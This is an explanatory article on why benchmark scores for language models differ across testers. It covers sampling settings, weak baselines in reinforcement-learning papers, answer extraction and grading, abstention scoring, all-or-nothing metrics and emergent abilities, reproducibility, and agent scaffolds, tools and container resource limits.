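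Testers cannot always set the same temperature for every model. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have no temperature control. They therefore run at a fixed default.

A limit on reply length penalises models that write a lot before they answer. If the limit cuts a reply off before the final answer, the grader marks it wrong, even if the reasoning was good. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduced scores by amounts that varied with the model and the test. They also compiled the published settings for 21 open reasoning models on AIME 2024. The limits ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, the temperatures from 0 to 0.7, and the number of attempts behind each pass@1 score from 1 to 64.

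### New methods and weak baselines

A researcher who proposes a new training method usually tests a model before and after training. This comparison can mislead even if both tests use the same prompt and settings. If the prompt suits the original model badly, part of the improvement may come from the model learning to handle that prompt, and a better prompt would have produced that part without any training.

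Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in a 2025 essay that this had happened in much of the recent work on reinforcement learning. Most of the seven widely shared papers they examined reported scores for the original models well below official figures or results from standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested. The likely causes they list include unsuitable prompt formats, temperatures and length limits, and failures to read the model's answers.

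One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, attracted attention by reporting that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, 16.4 points with rewards based only on the format of its answers, and 28.8 points with correct rewards. But the paper reported a score of about 49% before training, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Two other training papers, *SimpleRL-Zoo* and *Absolute Zero*, had reported 63.6% and 64.8%. With 64.3% as the starting score, the three gains shrink to about 6, 1 and 14 points.

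In another of the seven papers, Wang and colleagues trained models on a single math problem. Results from three papers show how much the apparent benefit for Qwen2.5-Math-7B depends on the starting point.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, official chat template | 50.6% | Wu and colleagues |
| Original model, baseline in the one-problem study | 51.0% | Wang and colleagues |
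| Original model, standardised settings | 64.3% | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Original model, no chat template | 72.2% | Wu and colleagues |
| Original model, training problem shown as a solved example | 75.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| After reinforcement learning on that problem | 79.2% | Wang and colleagues |

The training added 28.2 points to the paper's own baseline, but Wang and colleagues also reported that the trained model scored only 3.8 points higher than the original model with one solved example in its prompt. The training did more for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Its score rose from 36.0% to 59.0% with the solved example and to 72.8% with training, so the solved example does not account for all of the gain.

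A further experiment tested how much of the improvement came from format. Training the smaller model on 1,209 problems and rewarding any reply from which a program could read a final answer, right or wrong, raised its score to 65.0%. Rewarding correct answers brought it to 73.6%. More than three-quarters of the gain therefore required no information about which answers were right.

Wang and colleagues had a second language model mark the replies, with instructions to accept a correct answer wherever it appeared. The original model's score hardly changed, from 36.0% to 35.8%, which indicates that under that prompt it was failing to reach the correct answers rather than giving them in a form the grader could not read. Misread answers can also lower a baseline score, and Lyu found that they accounted for most of the apparent gain in some other comparisons.

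Chandak and colleagues took the trained models' scores from the papers claiming gains and the original models' scores from other sources, so their own comparison also mixes protocols. Better settings might have raised the trained models' scores too, leaving the gain intact. Chandak and colleagues could not check this directly because, to their knowledge, the trained models had not been released. The essay therefore shows that the evidence for the claimed gains was inadequate, but not that the gains were zero.

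Hochlehnert and colleagues could do the fairer test on publicly available models. They ran the original and trained models with the same software, tuned the sampling settings for each model, used the appropriate prompt template, and averaged results over ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (original) | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
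| Open-RS1 (trained from it) | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| Open-RS3 (trained from it) | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| DeepScaleR (trained from it) | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (original) | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Oat-Zero-7B (trained from it) | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (Alibaba's own version) | 15.7% | 10.7% | 82.9% |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but in the rerun the models were statistically indistinguishable from the original model. DeepScaleR's improvement held up, including on the newer AIME 2025. Oat-Zero kept a 15-point lead over its original model on MATH-500, so reinforcement learning had helped there, but Alibaba's ordinary instruction-tuned version scored higher still. Oat-Zero's improvement on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025, which the researchers took as a sign of overfitting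 to older tests.

Leaked test questions may also have contributed to the gains from random rewards. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards reliably improved performance but random rewards did not. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised many answers, and that even random rewards helped it to retrieve them once it had learned the expected format. On this account, the unsuitable template lowered the original model's score and the leak raised the trained model's score. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the cause of the random-reward gains as unsettled, because the training algorithm or the strength of the original model could instead explain them.

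### Do prompts still matter for reasoning models?

Most of the large effects above come from base models and small models. Epoch AI says the prompt usually makes little difference to modern reasoning models on simple question sets. It found no significant effect when it tested gpt-oss, but the test was too small to be conclusive.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) provides stronger evidence from eight reasoning models, tested on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts. One prompt just asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method of reasoning, and the third told it to reply with only a letter. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between prompts. GPT-5, for example, scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Shuffling the answer options had no significant effect either.

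A better prompt could hardly raise scores this close to 100%, though a bad one could still have lowered them. The weaker models are more informative. QwQ-32B stayed between 93.2% and 93.3%, and a distilled model with seven billion parameters stayed between 56.6% and 57.9%. Ku could not establish that the small models' scores were equal to within two points, but a ten-point difference would have been obvious.

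The study also shows how easily a prompt effect can appear by chance. On a separate test of 77 questions, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three prompts, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%.

*Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (Salah and Muneer, 2026) tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems with and without the instruction "Solve this step by step". The instruction lowered the model's score by 7.7 points at a temperature of 0.7 and raised it by 7.7 points at 1.0. Each difference was three problems, with one attempt per problem, so the experiment is too small to show that the best prompt depends on the temperature.

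Changing how much a model reasons has a clearer effect than changing the wording. When Ku turned reasoning off, GPT-5 lost 3.4 points on the 1,037 questions and Claude Opus 4 lost 2.5. In Salah and Muneer's harder test, Grok-4.1 scored 53.8% with reasoning and 9.0% without it at a temperature of 0. A tester trying to explain a suspicious gap between current models on plain question sets should therefore check the reasoning and length settings before the wording.

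The finding does not extend to every kind of test. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reproduced four benchmarks, including MMLU and the engineering test MatSciBench. Prompt design shifted accuracy by 5 to 9 points, and the same change could help on one type of task and hurt on another. Removing tools from MatSciBench had a much larger effect. A prompt that improves a model's score on one benchmark can therefore lower it on another, and a tester who uses one prompt for a whole collection of tests will favour some models on some of them.

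Epoch AI also finds that prompts can have a large effect when a model acts as an agent. An agent's prompt may explain which tools it has, how to call them and when to stop, and a misunderstanding at an early step can spoil the steps that follow. But testers often change the tools and the surrounding software along with the prompt, so wording alone does not explain the differences they measure.

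## Reading the answer and marking it

In 2023, LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, had two MMLU scores, 63.7% and 48.8%. The lower one came from the software behind the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and readers noticed that it was far below the figure in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that gave the same models the same MMLU questions with nearly the same prompt. The programs differed mainly in how they obtained the model's answer.

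### Three ways to read one model

A tester can compare the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens, or read a reply the model writes. One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The right option is A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4", and option C is "via hexokinase". Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives a 40% probability to "Glucose", 25% to A, 20% to C, 10% to B and 5% to D.

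- The original MMLU code, from the University of California, Berkeley, compares only the four letters. A has the highest probability of the four, so the model gets the point.
- HELM, an evaluation library from Stanford University, takes the model's most likely next token as its answer. Here that is "Glucose", which is not the right letter, so the model gets nothing.
- EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of whole options, letter and text together. If the model would follow A with the exact text of option A 40% of the time, that option's total is 25% × 40%, or 10%. If it would follow C with the text of option C 60% of the time, that total is 12%. C wins, and the model gets nothing.

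Multiplying probabilities token by token also tends to penalise long options, which is why some programs adjust for length.

The scores of real models differed just as the example suggests they could.

| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
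| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

On MMLU, LLaMA 65B leads Falcon 40B by 7.8 points with the original code and by 6.6 with HELM, but trails it by 3.9 with the EleutherAI version. MMLU has too many questions for chance to explain that reversal. Adding a constant would not convert one version's scores into another's, because comparing whole options lowered LLaMA 65B's score by 15 points and raised GPT-NeoX's by seven. Small differences in the prompts may account for some of these changes. Volunteers later rewrote the EleutherAI code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard.

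Hugging Face did not name a best method. Comparing the probabilities of the four option letters gave the highest average scores, but it also rules out every other reply, which may help weak models too much. Many companies that sell access to their models don't reveal these probabilities, so testers of those models have to read generated text. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found that switching between probabilities and generated text changed the scores of eight models, by up to 40.9 points, though the median change was 2.8.

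### Finding the answer in the reply

Most extraction software uses regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. The code for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, looks for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. If that fails, it looks for the last letter that stands alone, and if that fails too, it picks an option at random. *ABCD* (2026) used a close copy of the first pattern and found a match in over 95% of replies from most models, but in only 70–80% of replies from two DeepSeek models. That left 20–30% of the DeepSeek replies to the fallback rules, compared with under 5% for most models.

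Hasan and Lwowski (2026) measured how much such fallbacks can change a score in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*. They examined the scoring code of eight published benchmarks for models that take images as input, and found that six assign the model an answer option even when its reply names none. One of the six, MMAD, tests industrial inspection. When asked whether a part was defective, a model replied, "The object is a nail." MMAD's code chose "Yes" because it was the option spelled most like that sentence, and marked the reply correct.

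Hasan and Lwowski stored five models' replies to 1,670 MMAD questions and marked them twice, once with the closest-spelling rule and once with a rule that counts every unreadable reply as wrong. Three models answered with readable letters and scored the same both times. Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% with the closest-spelling rule and 44.4% with the stricter one, and Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% and 52.2%. The gap between Pixtral and Llama stays at about eight points under both rules because both models often failed to give a letter. But switching rules changes the gap between either of them and the other three models by more than 20 points.

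People who could not see the correct answers read 110 of the replies that the scoring software could not read, to check which rule was more accurate. The models had committed to an option in only 23% of these replies, yet the closest-spelling rule marked 72% as correct. The stricter rule marked all of them wrong, including the 17% in which the model had given the right answer in words, such as "No." Counting unreadable replies as wrong was therefore the smaller error on this sample.

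Software can also find more than one answer in a reply. A reasoning model may mention several letters before it settles on one, so the extraction rule has to specify which to keep. Eleven of the thirteen versions of the test program released with MMAD keep the last match, and two keep the first. Hasan and Lwowski found that this choice changed one reasoning model's score by 9.5 points, even though every reply contained a readable letter.

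A more flexible extractor helps with replies that pattern matching misses. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared several extraction methods with human readers on multiple-choice tests, using small models of one to eight billion parameters. When the models reasoned step by step, pattern matching found no answer in 8.2% of replies and gave an accuracy of 57.6%, compared with 60.3% for xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. This 2.7-point gap is closer to the usual size of the problem than the MMAD result. In the cybersecurity audit, changing the extraction rule shifted the affected models' scores by a median of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7.

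Differences that large usually mean that the software has lost nearly all of a model's answers. This can happen when replies are cut off. RedSage-Bench, one of the audited benchmarks, set the models' software to stop generating at the first line break. Qwen3.6, a reasoning model from Alibaba, produces a line break in its reasoning before it reaches an answer, so every reply ended up empty. Berriche and colleagues let the model finish, removed the reasoning and then looked for the answer, which raised its score by 85.9 points. An error that large is easy to notice, but if the same setting had cut off one reply in twenty, the model would have looked only slightly weaker.

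### Equivalent answers in mathematics

In a mathematics test without answer options, the grader also has to recognise the same quantity in different notations. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) studied MGSM, 250 school problems that translators put into ten languages. They began with code from the data-science site Kaggle that extracts answers by deleting commas and treating a full stop as a decimal point. If a model writes two thousand in the French manner, as "2.000", the code reads 2, and it reads a price of "18,00" as 1800. Some models also wrote their Bengali answers in Bengali digits, which the grader didn't match with the ordinary digits in the answer key.

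The researchers then changed the code to take the last number in the reply, allow for cents and convert Bengali digits. They used the same questions and replies in this comparison.

| Model and language | Kaggle's extraction | Revised extraction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, French | 88.4% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Bengali | 74.0% | 80.8% |

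With the new code, Claude's lead over GPT-5 in French shrinks from 8.4 points to 1.2, so most of it was spurious. In Bengali, the smaller of Google's two Gemma models led the larger one by almost 29 points under the old code, but the larger one leads under the new code. A reader who saw only the first column might well have attributed these gaps to the models' training data. Mistranslated questions had also lowered the scores, and after Peter and colleagues corrected them, GPT-5 reached 98.4% in French.

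The Open LLM Leaderboard had the same kind of problem on a larger scale. Its mathematics test, MATH-Hard, has 1,324 competition-style problems, and the grader accepted an answer only if the model introduced it with a set sentence and closed with "I hope it is correct." The prompt showed five solved examples in this form. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a post on the leaderboard's forum, ChuckMcSneed pointed out that this Alibaba model scored far below its base model. Hugging Face's staff replied that the grader didn't count the model's answers, even correct ones, because the model wasn't using the required sentence.

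In 2025, the company replaced the grader with a program called Math-Verify and marked all 3,751 submitted models again. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes failures at three stages of the old process:

- Extraction. The grader found nothing when a model put its answer in a typeset box or wrote "So it's 1/9".
- Conversion to a mathematical object. Intervals, matrices and "100%" all defeated the software, and it read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0.
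- Comparison with the answer key. The grader treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, and also "k = 1" and "1".

The average model got credit for 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 points. The ranking changed because the gains depended on how each model wrote its answers. Qwen models more than doubled their scores. DeepSeek models almost tripled theirs, mostly because they put their answers in boxes. The top 20 on the mathematics test changed completely, and some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking, although its top four stayed the same.

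Most readers will expect a column headed "MATH" to measure mathematics, even if one could defend the old grader by saying that following the format of five examples is itself a skill. Berriche and colleagues checked their eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that none listed format-following among the abilities it was meant to test. A grader can also be too generous. Accepting 0.333333 for 1/3 is reasonable on most problems but wrong on one that asks for an exact fraction, so a higher score after re-marking does not by itself prove that the new grader is better. In this case there was also outside evidence against the old grader, whose scores for Qwen models were well below those that Alibaba reported.

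### Models as graders

When a question has no options and the right answer can take many forms, testers often ask a second language model to grade the reply, giving it the question and a reference answer. This is usually more accurate than matching text. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compared three graders on 240 replies that the researchers had also labelled themselves. A Qwen model agreed with the human-checked labels on 97.1% of replies and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 95.4%, while a program that looked for known forms of the answer agreed on 83.8%.

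Two accurate graders can still differ in how lenient they are. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) used ten reasoning models to mark 600 question-and-answer pairs as right or wrong. The models were 96.5% accurate on average, and the design of the grading setup rarely changed their accuracy, but it did change their leniency. A more detailed grading prompt lowered leniency by 28.9 points, and switching to another grading model shifted it by up to 56.1 points. Since the models made so few errors overall, shifts this large presumably reflect whether a grader tends to pass wrong answers or fail right ones.

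A grader raises a model's score when it passes wrong answers and lowers it when it fails right ones. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and two graders each misjudge 3.5% of its replies. A grader that errs only by passing wrong answers would give the model 83.5%, while one that errs only by failing right answers would give it 76.5%. Two developers who used these graders for equally good models would publish scores seven points apart, even though both could correctly report that their grader was 96.5% accurate.

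The differences grow when the grader awards points on a scale. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, two grader models that tracked human scores equally well differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Replacing a grader with a newer model from the same family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Averaging repeated scores from the same grader made the results steadier but no more accurate, because the average keeps the grader's bias.

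Changing the grader usually affects rankings less than scores, provided that the same grader marks every model. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) had models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mark replies by 11 models acting as tutors. The graders agreed moderately well on individual cases, and their three rankings were almost the same, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. However, *Omni-Persona* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between two graders' rankings on its main measure but only 0.66 on another. Graders disagree less when the reference answers are short and definite. In the cybersecurity audit, replacing the grader moved scores by at most 0.22 points.

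A shared grader may still treat some models' replies differently from others'. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, used an automatic grader to mark each reply ten times and looked for replies that received conflicting marks. It found recurring patterns of phrasing that led to conflicting marks, and noted that current models often give long, elaborate replies to short questions. Checking a sample of each model's replies by hand, rather than one sample from the whole collection, would show whether the grader's errors are spread evenly across models.

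### Refusals, blanks and server errors

Benchmarks differ in how they score replies such as "I don't know", which are neither right nor wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

Two hypothetical models take a 100-question test. One answers every question and gets 50 right. The other answers only 50, gets 40 of them right and declines the rest.

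| Scoring rule | Always answers | Often declines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50% | 40% |
| Correct, out of questions attempted | 50% | 80% |
| F1 | 50% | 53% |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 0 | 30 |

The always-answering model wins by ten points on ordinary accuracy and loses under the other three rules. No scoring rule is neutral, because each penalizes wrong answers by a different amount, but testers can tell the models what the penalty is. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), another knowledge test, instructs models to answer only if they are confident and tells them that declining is better than being wrong. A model without this instruction might have guessed more often, so results with and without it are not comparable, even under the same scoring rule.

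Deciding whether a reply counts as declining also takes judgement, because a reply may express doubt and then name an answer. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the two model graders agreed in 97.5% of cases on whether a reply was an attempt. A simple program that looked only at the first sentence agreed with the main grader in 93.8% of cases.

Blank replies and server errors come from the software that runs the model, but they can affect the model's score. In a comparison of hosts, Epoch AI counted repeated failures as wrong answers. Several hosts of the open model GLM-4.6 rejected requests because too many were arriving, which substantially lowered the model's scores on those hosts. Other hosts returned empty replies or cut replies off before the length limit. Epoch AI counted failures this way because it wanted to measure the hosts. For the model scores on its benchmarking hub,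 it reruns failed requests until no errors remain, except in extreme cases. It also found that hosts handle newly released models worse than established ones, so testers who count errors as wrong answers will tend to understate the newest models' capabilities.

Leaving failed questions out of the total can also bias the score. If a host fails on 5% of requests at random, a model that would score 80% gets 76% when errors count as wrong and 80% when the tester drops them. But failures may not be random. Long replies are more likely to hit a time limit, and models tend to write more on hard questions, so dropping the failures can make the test easier. Berriche and colleagues found that the choice of total could change a score by as much as 99.8 points. A difference that large can arise when very few replies are readable. For example, if only two of a model's 1,000 replies are readable and both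 are right, it scores 100% on the readable replies but 0.2% on all the questions.

### All-or-nothing marks and partial credit

A scoring rule can also enlarge a gap without misreading a single reply. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one model gets each step right with probability 0.90, while another does so with probability 0.95. If the grader gives credit for each correct step, they score 90% and 95%. If the grader gives credit only when all 20 steps are right, and errors at different steps are independent, their scores are

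0.90²⁰ = 12% and 0.95²⁰ = 36%

The five-point gap has become a 24-point gap, and the stronger model now seems three times as good. Both comparisons are fair, since each applies one rule to both models. The all-or-nothing figure is appropriate when a single wrong step spoils the result, as in a long calculation, but it is a misleading measure of how much better the stronger model is at any one step. The formula also assumes that the steps are independent, so a model that notices and repairs its own mistakes will finish more tasks than the formula predicts.

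Comparing scores marked under different rules is far more misleading. If the weaker model's 90% with partial credit were set beside the stronger model's 36% without it, the weaker model would appear to be far ahead. A similar mismatch can occur between benchmarks with similar names or aims. Berriche and colleagues compared two pairs of closely similar tasks from CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, which test knowledge of cyber threats. On a scale where 1 means the two tasks rank the models identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated, the pairs scored only 0.29 and 0.24. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to differences in whether the benchmarks gave partial credit and whether they accepted alternative names for the right answer.

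### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The arithmetic of all-or-nothing marking is also central to a dispute about how AI abilities grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored near zero or at chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Such jumps worried some people concerned with safety, because a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

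Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. For example, accuracy per step could rise steadily across a series of ever larger models.

| Accuracy per step | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The left column rises gradually, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 200 questions, the model in the top row would most likely score exactly zero, and a reader might conclude it had no ability.

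The three researchers tested this explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 models with multiplication and addition problems. When they marked only exact answers as correct, performance jumped as the models got larger. When they counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With more test questions, they could also detect that the small models' accuracy was above zero. They then looked at claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match with the reference text and the other giving all or no credit for a multiple-choice answer. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

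Jason Wei, the lead researcher on the 2022 paper, answered that exact correctness is often what people want. For 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is closer than a wildly wrong number, but it is still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. This is a good reason to keep reporting exact-match scores, but it doesn't show that the jump was unforeseeable. Someone who had tracked accuracy per token could have seen the improvement coming.

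Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenged this explanation more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, instead of by size. On some tasks, including MMLU and school mathematics, models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level and then began to improve. The pattern remained when they replaced right-or-wrong marking with metrics that vary smoothly with the probability of the correct answer, so a harsh metric can't fully explain the pattern on those tasks.

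Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo did not claim that real jumps are impossible, so the two sets of results are compatible. The metric explains why many reported jumps are so sharp, especially on arithmetic and other tasks with long exact answers, but some thresholds remain when the metric changes. When two models are compared, a score near zero on an all-or-nothing test is a poor measure of how far behind a model is, because it may need only a small improvement at each step to catch up.

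### Rerunning a published test

A tester who uses the same evaluation library and scoring rule may still not reproduce a published result. In *Every Eval Ever*, which proposes a common format for test results, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three small open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 HELM benchmarks. They compared their results with HELM's official records question by question, and could match their questions to HELM's in 39 of the 42 comparisons.

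All three failures involved Entity-Matching, a benchmark that asks whether two product listings describe the same item. The official run and the rerun each had 1,000 examples, numbered the same way, but no example appeared in both. HELM draws its examples at random from a table, with a fixed starting point so that everyone should get the same ones. A newer version of pandas, a common data-handling program, put the rows in a different order, so the same draw picked different examples. Anyone who matched the results by number would have compared answers to unrelated questions without any warning.

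The largest disagreement among the matched results was for Pythia on SyntheticReasoning-Natural, a reasoning test. In the official run, each reply began with a line break. HELM treated this as the signal to stop and trimmed the reply to nothing, so the grader gave it zero. In the rerun, the replies contained text and earned low but nonzero scores. The official run appears to have used a commercial host, while the rerun used the researchers' own machines. The official zero therefore resulted from how the software delivered the text, much like the empty Qwen3.6 replies on RedSage-Bench.

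On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, the two sides gave the same mark in about 92% of cases for all three models. This test samples at a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has probability p of getting a question right, two independent runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

because both must succeed or both must fail. With p at 4% on every question, agreement would be 92%. But chance may not be the only cause. HELM's settings called for five replies per question, and the rerun kept five, while the official records contain only one. The official scores labelled as the best of five are identical to the single-reply scores, so a comparison with the rerun would partly be a comparison of pass@1 with pass@5.

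Disagreement on individual questions doesn't always change a model's average, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The three models are also old and weak, and replies from current models may be easier to parse. The researchers found these faults only because both sides had kept the individual replies, as a table of percentages would not have shown them. Smaller disagreements remained, mainly for Pythia, and Batzner and colleagues could not tell from the records whether they came from numerical precision, how the text was split into tokens, or some other difference in how the two systems ran the model.

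## Tools, budgets and question sets in agent tests

A model acting as an agent works through a task in many steps, using software and machines that the tester supplies. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, is a typical agent test. According to OpenAI, the agent receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and has to write a change that fixes the fault. It must find the right files, run the program, read the error messages and try again. A language model only produces text, so other software has to carry out these actions and return the results to it.

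### What a scaffold supplies

In an agent test, the scaffold is the software that runs the model. It controls the instructions, the sampling settings, which tools the model can use, how many steps it can take, what happens when a command fails, and which parts of a long session the model can still see. If a scaffold passes on only the first 100 lines of each command's output and the error message is on line 150, the model has to guess what went wrong. The same model could read the message in a scaffold that passes on the full output.

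Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. If those figures are percentage points, they amount to up to 55 and 75 of the 500 problems. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) reports a similar effect for an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers behind SWE-agent, an early scaffold, improved its results by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model.

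An agent test score measures a model and its scaffold together. Giving two models the same scaffold removes the most obvious mismatch, but the choice of scaffold can still widen or narrow the gap between their scores. Epoch AI finds that scaffolds matter more for weaker models.

Tools can make an even larger difference. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that removing tools from the engineering test MatSciBench lowered the score of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, from 74% to 38%. Many engineering questions involve calculations that a model can do more reliably by running a program.

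How much tools help depends on both the test and the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results with and without tools for three of the company's models.

| Test (without tools → with tools) | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography (reading specialised charts) | 42.6% → 86.2% | 36.6% → 84.2% | 29.6% → 83.0% |
| BenchCAD (writing code for machine parts; scale of 0 to 1) | 0.437 → 0.843 | 0.376 → 0.675 | 0.366 → 0.821 |
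| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 60.9% → 65.0% | 57.8% → 63.8% | 56.6% → 63.6% |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 85.4% → 85.1% | 82.7% → 87.1% | 83.4% → 85.5% |

On Chartography, Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 13 points without tools but by only 3.2 with them. On BenchCAD, Fable 5 is slightly ahead of Opus 5 without tools and far behind with them. Comparing models with tools and comparing them without tools are both fair, but they measure different things. Readers could easily make an unfair comparison from the same results, because Anthropic's Chartography chart includes only a no-tools score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from a run by the test's developer, Surge AI. A reader who compared that score with Fable 5.1's 86.2% with tools would mistake about 44 points of help from tools for a difference between the models.

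How a scaffold presents documents also affects scores. OfficeQA Pro asks questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Anthropic gave its models the extracted text, and Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with looser safeguards, scored 67.1%. Databricks, which created the test, had Fable 5 read the pages as images and reported 57.9%.

### Memory, processors and time limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on how much the size of the machine running an agent's commands affects its score. The company's engineers had noticed that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the containers, the isolated environments in which the agent works.

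The benchmark's makers recommend an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system reserved that amount and shut down any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly. To measure the effect, the engineers ran one Claude model on the same tasks with the same scaffold under six resource settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amounts to no limit.

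| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strict | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the resources prevented many crashes but barely affected the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4, so more than half of that rise must have come from something other than avoided crashes. With plenty of memory, the agent could install large software packages and run demanding tests that had been impossible under the limit.

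A memory limit can favour one model over another even when both run on identical machines. One Terminal-Bench task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models first install a standard collection of data science packages, and under a strict limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. Both approaches can succeed under a generous limit, so a strict one favours models that happen to use less memory.

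The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 of its problems ten times each, and five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The effect had the same direction in Anthropic's other models, but the company has not rigorously tested those of other developers. It also saw success rates vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but did not formally measure this. It advises treating leads of less than three points on agent tests with suspicion unless the testers have documented and matched their resources.

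Benchmark makers can reduce the problem. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows more time and gives some tasks more memory and processing power, and Anthropic considers it much less sensitive to resources than earlier versions. Anthropic's own results support this: it measured 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, while the public leaderboard lists 51.8% and 44.5%. Anthropic's scores alone have standard errors of up to two points, so the differences from the leaderboard could be due to chance.

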